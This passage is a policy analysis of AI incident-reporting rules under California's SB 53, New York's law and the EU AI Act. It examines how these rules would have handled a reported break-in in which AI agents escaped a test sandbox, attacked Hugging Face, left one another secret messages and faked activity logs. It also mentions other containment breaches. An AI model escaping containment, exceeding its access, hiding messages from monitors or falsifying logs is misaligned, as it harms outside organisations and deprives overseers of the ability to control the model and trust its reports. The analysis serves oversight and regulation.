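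Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's clause on deception could apply. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so it does not fall under that exclusion, contrary to KQED's view that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of test.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine each condition of the clause and conclude that the law arguably did not apply. They expected the last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet. When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

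The case for a report grew stronger in late August, when the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The last condition is still open to argument. The agents stole test answers and hurt nobody, but about 700 of them cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered, which makes a much worse attack easier to imagine. Snow spoke before those findings came out, and Cal OES would have had good reason to reconsider the question.

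The clause's main defect is that a lawyer can reasonably argue either way about whether an incident must be reported. Arnold and Llerena observe that a developer has to establish whether an incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe before it owes a report, although the report is supposed to help officials find that out.

Even if the clause had applied, California's deadline would have allowed OpenAI to report after it told the public on 21 July. If OpenAI discovered its role on 16 July, California's 15 days would have ended on 31 July, ten days after the public announcement. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 19 July, two days before the announcement.

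Earlier signs would have been more useful to report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on the company's own investigation, and Mission Local dates the first irregular activity to May. If a law had covered any escape from a sandbox, and OpenAI's staff had recognised one on 26 June, a report would have been due in New York on 29 June, ten days before the attack started. In California it would have been due on 11 July, during the attack. But a deadline doesn't help if a developer fails to recognise what its agents are doing, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

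State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener is probably right, since nobody would have had to prove deception, though lawyers could still have argued about the degree of risk. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have mattered more. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI invited them, and they agreed to cover just 18 days and not to examine the company's safeguards or its response.

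OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws on its first page, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, which are activities that endanger a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he objects to.

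Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, yet tested them without their usual safeguards in an environment they could escape from, and ignored or missed signs that they had already escaped. He also accuses the company of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. The complaint lists other targets of the attack, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own internal systems.

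OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

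Other companies' experience partly supports Pusateri. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems, and Meta has disclosed incidents too. These incidents do not rebut the charge that OpenAI missed warnings about its own agents. The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. The complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

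According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state obtained that figure through an investigation months after the break-in. If OpenAI had been required to report each escape, even in a single paragraph, officials would have seen the pattern as it developed.

### Abilities that nobody has used yet

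Incident-reporting rules give little early warning, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. In April 2026 the model's hacking abilities alarmed federal agencies but had not injured anyone. It also broke out of an isolated system, but SB 53 would not count that as deception because a researcher had challenged it to do so. Anthropic could have kept such a model internal for months without having an incident to report.

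The summaries of internal use are much closer to what a monitoring office needs, because they can cover capabilities that have harmed nobody, in unreleased models. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. No federal agency has had a legal right to anything similar since President Trump revoked Biden's order.

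The duty shares two weaknesses with the federal reporting scheme under Biden. Developers may submit summaries as rarely as once a quarter, and the summaries have to cover only the assessments they have made. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards a company for testing less thoroughly unless the law sets a minimum standard. California's law only partly addresses this problem, by requiring large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they assess internal risks.

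Those frameworks must also state the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and what the company will do about it. The law forbids developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains. A developer that fails to do what its framework promises can therefore break the law even if no one has been hurt.

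The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of this twice. In February 2026 it claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, which it believed this one lacked. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitutes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that in September the group said OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its newest models, including one on loss of control.

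The February dispute is the more worrying one for a monitoring office because OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the test and decided that its model had not reached the threshold. An official who wanted to disagree would have needed access to the model and the skill to test it.

### Can these offices judge a capability report?

Both offices have the skills to handle an incident with visible damage. Cal OES has a cyber center and is used to deciding quickly who must respond to an emergency. The Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017, and it knows how to question companies that are reluctant to share information.

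A report that a new model can design dangerous proteins is harder to assess. A bank examiner or an emergency planner cannot tell whether the test was realistic, and even a virologist could not judge that from a few plain sentences. An office with two or three good specialists could at least ask the developer the right questions and recognise when to call for help. It would still need someone to run the tests, and for biological or nuclear risks the most suitable people work for the federal government.

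Both states could therefore be most useful by receiving reports and passing them on quickly. California's law lets Cal OES or the Attorney General share incident reports with the federal government, but it requires Cal OES to limit access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. These summaries are the state's best source of early warning, but Cal OES is less able to interpret them than the US centre would be. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because states often lack the resources and expertise for national security questions.

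A small amendment could require Cal OES to send the US centre any summary that describes a serious cyber, biological or loss-of-control risk, within a few days and under the same secrecy rules. The centre would have to be willing to receive the summary and able to keep it from officials who might use it against the company.

### The dispute over federal override

Some federal politicians would prefer states to stay out of AI regulation. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". He wanted to avoid "50 discordant" sets of state rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

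Supporters of an override argue that companies should not have to satisfy dozens of different regulators, and that national security belongs to the federal government. The national security argument is strong, but the argument about multiple regulators is weaker for incident reports, because California, New York and Illinois, which has a similar law, define a critical safety incident identically. A company could send nearly the same few sentences to each office. Registration, fees and any rules that New York adds later would burden companies more.

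Opponents reply that an override would remove the only mandatory reports. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress to reject an override in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They wanted to keep the power to apply existing laws to AI and to write new ones. Bonta's lawsuit a year later applied existing laws, so an override aimed only at laws written for AI might not stop it.

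In *X.AI v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court has to decide whether California may make AI companies disclose information about their training data. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which supports the state, calls it one of the first federal appeals over AI transparency rules. A broad ruling against California could encourage companies to challenge SB 53, although the case concerns a different law and a confidential report to a government office is probably easier to defend than a public disclosure.

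No federal override of the state laws had taken effect by November 2026. California was still working out how to implement SB 53, and New York's start date was less than two months away. A compromise is possible because both laws let the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. Congress could create a single national reporting requirement with a 72-hour deadline and direct the reports to an office that tests models. If it overrode the state laws without creating such a requirement, developers could again decide for themselves what to tell the government.

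## The European AI Office and its expert alerts

The European Union gave one office the authority to demand reports and to test AI models to check them. California and New York can demand reports, but neither state has an office that can test models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in early 2024. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and national governments adopted later that year, gave the Commission wide powers over general-purpose AI models, and the office exercises them on its behalf. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so the office had two years to prepare. Neither the British institute nor the US centre has comparable powers.

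### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan their computing before training starts, so a notification could arrive months before the model goes on sale. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the condition, so the office learns that a large model is coming and very little about what it can do.

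The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability, according to a tender notice from the office published in lrvalstybe.lt's *Belgija*. Lucilla Sioli, the office's director, told members of the European Parliament in May 2026 that fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, Agence Europe reported. The Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

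These powers did not yet apply when EU officials sought access to Claude Mythos Preview. The officials tried for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, The Next Web reports. The American cybersecurity agency CISA received the model at about the same time. If the powers had applied in April, the Commission would have had a legal basis for demanding access. Anthropic could still have argued that the model was not yet on the European market because it was not on general sale. Most of the Act's duties begin when a model is placed on that market.

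### How a qualified alert works

Article 90 of the Act also lets a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which advises the AI Office, issue a formal warning about a general-purpose model, called a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must have reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground would be useful if a developer had failed to notify the Commission.

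*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure that would apply if, for example, some members suspected that a new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus.

1. A majority of the whole panel, at least 31 of 60 members, must vote for the alert.
2. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel. Under Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the alert must identify a contact at the developer, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can add other relevant information, including what it has gathered on its own initiative.
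3. The office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It may ask for more information first, and the two weeks then start when the panel has supplied it.
4. The office either closes the alert or decides to use its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
5. If the office acts, three members of the panel advise the Commission on what to do.

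The Commission must therefore consider the alert and reach a decision, but it does not have to test the model or warn a hospital or vaccine maker. The regulation requires the office to give the panel reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for company information, but not when it closes an alert.

At least 20 panel members must support a request for a developer's documents, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to make it. Only the member leading the task and up to two colleagues may see any documents the developer provides. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert might therefore have to come from people who had not seen the main evidence. A full summary for the whole panel, without the trade secrets, would help, but the regulation does not provide for one.

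The procedure is also slow. If the office took two weeks to approve the request, the developer two weeks to answer, the panel one week to vote and the office another two weeks to process the alert, seven weeks would pass before an evaluation began. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, and the delay would take up a large part of that time.

The office can use its powers without an alert, so the panel's power to issue one is most valuable when officials are reluctant to act. Their reasons may be political. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026. Closing an alert backed by most of a 60-member panel would be harder than ignoring a worried scientist's letter. Members cannot work for AI developers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence. But the Commission,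 which the panel advises, appoints the members and their chair, so the panel is less independent of the Commission than of companies.

### Incident deadlines and model reports

The Act tells developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which can be interpreted in different ways. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and completed in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines instead. They run from the day a company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report.

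| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company has less time to report a cyberattack than a death. An attack may still be spreading, so officials can do more with an early report.

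If OpenAI had learned on 16 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the code would have required a report by 21 July, the day the company told the public. New York's law would have required it two days earlier, and California's ten days later. The code also avoids the main problem with the state laws, because it does not require the company to determine whether the agents had deceived anyone.

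The code's model reports are more useful for early warning because they do not depend on an accident. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company describes the model, explains why it considers the release acceptable, and records how it identified, tested and reduced the risks. It must include any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office should receive this document by the release date, though in some cases the company can send a shorter interim report then and the full one up to 15 working days later. The office could therefore read about a new model's virology capabilities as late as three weeks after customers began using it. A draft sent a month before release would be more useful to a monitoring office.

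The code also requires each company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangements work. This should give officials a named person to call, which companies and American agencies both lacked during the Mythos response. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies a checklist for assigning these responsibilities, but the Commission published it only in October 2026, nearly three months after enforcement began.

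### What signing changes

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A company that signs can use the code to show compliance, while one that does not must show it some other way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When a company does not sign, the main thing a monitoring office loses is the fixed timetable, since the company could argue that a report after three weeks was still "without undue delay".

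By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta refused in July, saying the code created legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the deadlines and model reports. The first published list of signatories included no Chinese developers. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, so their absence is probably a bigger gap than Meta's.

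### Slow recruitment

The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when the office began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year later it had "more than 100 experts" (data.europa.eu, *The European AI Office*). By June 2026 it had passed 140, according to the figure that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave MEPs that month (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

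Most of those people do not monitor models, as the office also promotes AI research, innovation and the use of AI in health care. Virkkunen said that just over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a total of 71 in that unit and the compliance unit. That is more than twice the staff of the US centre, but the MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200.

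In 2025, Transformer found several causes of the office's staffing problems. Recent job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed very little, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and officials also felt pressure to balance nationalities. Britain's institute, which could pay more and hire from almost any country, had attracted at least two of the office's staff that year.

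The delays affected senior posts too. In September 2025 the safety unit had no head. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce an appointment until about 20 months later, in mid-2026. The adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office still attracted some strong specialists, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute.

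A larger intake is due in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 posts spread over that year and reserved the right to cancel them if the budget fell short. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 additional staff who would begin monitoring companies, which could suggest that they were already ready to start. The advertised posts begin with one-year contracts, which can be extended to six years in total. One type of recruit would sort incoming messages and notice when companies missed deadlines. The office expects reports within two days, so it needs people for this work from the start, but the Commission was still advertising for them after the reporting rules had taken effect.

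Eight think tanks have asked in a letter for the office to have 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) on the Czech site AI Founders. The article gives the current team as 36, which suggests that the letter's count covers only one of the two units.

### Buying expertise from outside

The office has filled part of the gap with contractors. In May 2025 it invited bids for six contracts worth €9 million in total, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the contracts cover particular risks, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

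*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and its partners will work out how someone might misuse a model, build tests for the most worrying cases and assess frontier models. One partner, SecureBio (2026), announced its role in February, nine months after the office invited bids. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US centre for similar tests.

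Hiring specialists this way avoids EU pay scales and citizenship rules. A supplier that works for both governments may also make their results easier to compare, though a weakness in its tests could mislead both. Contractors cannot replace permanent staff, however, because someone in the office still has to decide which model to test next and whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or the test was poor.

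The Commission also took more than a year to assemble the scientific panel. It adopted the panel's rules in March 2025, accepted applications from June to September, and appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. At least four-fifths had to be nationals of an EU country or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any of these countries. These quotas help win the trust of 27 governments, but they could exclude an excellent virologist whose country already has three members. Members serve two-year terms alongside other work, and the Commission pays them only for tasks that the office requests, so an expert who prepares an alert on their own initiative may not be paid for it.

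### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned, although under the original Act, models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament approved in June 2026, did not delay these powers, but it postponed rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. According to Politis, the new dates are December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

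The office opened secure channels for complaints and whistleblowers and sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In Mätzler's experience, officials had been very cooperative until then.

The earlier break-in at Hugging Face fell in a legal grey area because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October.

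The exemption may not cover this incident. The Next Web described one of the two models involved, Sol, as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI could hardly call the exercise pre-release testing of that model. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the incident involved Hugging Face's live systems. But the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials, so a court might not apply that exclusion to an escape. The Commission should settle the question in guidance before the next incident, because dangerous abilities often appear first in a developer's own tests.

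Despite the uncertainty, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It asked whether each case had affected the EU and what the companies had each changed since. The panel supplied some of the questions after a special meeting on 9 October. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

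The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert by early December. It first met in person on 23 November and was still defining its initial work. Its contribution to the information requests may have been more useful than an alert, since officials already knew about the break-ins and needed help asking about them. Article 90 will not be properly tested until the panel suspects something that the office has missed or would prefer not to pursue.

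Critics think the office has moved too slowly. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. An open letter from three civil society groups, joined by MEPs and researchers, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing a company used and how its models scored. This criticism is more useful than the complaint about speed. The office can compel OpenAI to answer questions about an escaped agent, but the reliability of the answers depends on the logs behind them and on having someone who can read those logs.

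### Small models and specialised tools

The Act's threshold, like the American one, can miss a small but dangerous model, such as one trained on a larger model's answers. The Act therefore lets the Commission place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the systemic-risk category, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users, among other things.

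The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops, though it was still 10^25 in July 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object to a change, so designating one model would usually be quicker. Having both powers is better than the American approach of fixing a number and hoping to update it, provided that somebody tests enough small models to know which ones to designate. A unit of about 40 people cannot test every new model, so it makes sense to let 60 outside scientists suggest which ones to test.

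These rules, including those on designation and Article 90, cover only general-purpose models, so they probably do not apply to a program that only designs proteins, however dangerous its designs. Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. A similar clause in the Act would let the panel raise an alert about such a program.

The AI Office also has less access to classified information than its counterparts. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission has no intelligence agency like GCHQ or the NSA. If a model describes part of a nuclear weapon, the office may have to ask a member state with nuclear expertise whether the description is accurate, and that government can decline to answer.

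Cyber risks are easier to handle because the EU has a cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports the Commission. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. ENISA can help warn European network operators, but it does not collect intelligence on which foreign groups are planning attacks. The office could make standing agreements with a few national agencies, which would check sensitive findings within days. These agreements would not require changes to the EU treaties, though each government would still decide how much to share.
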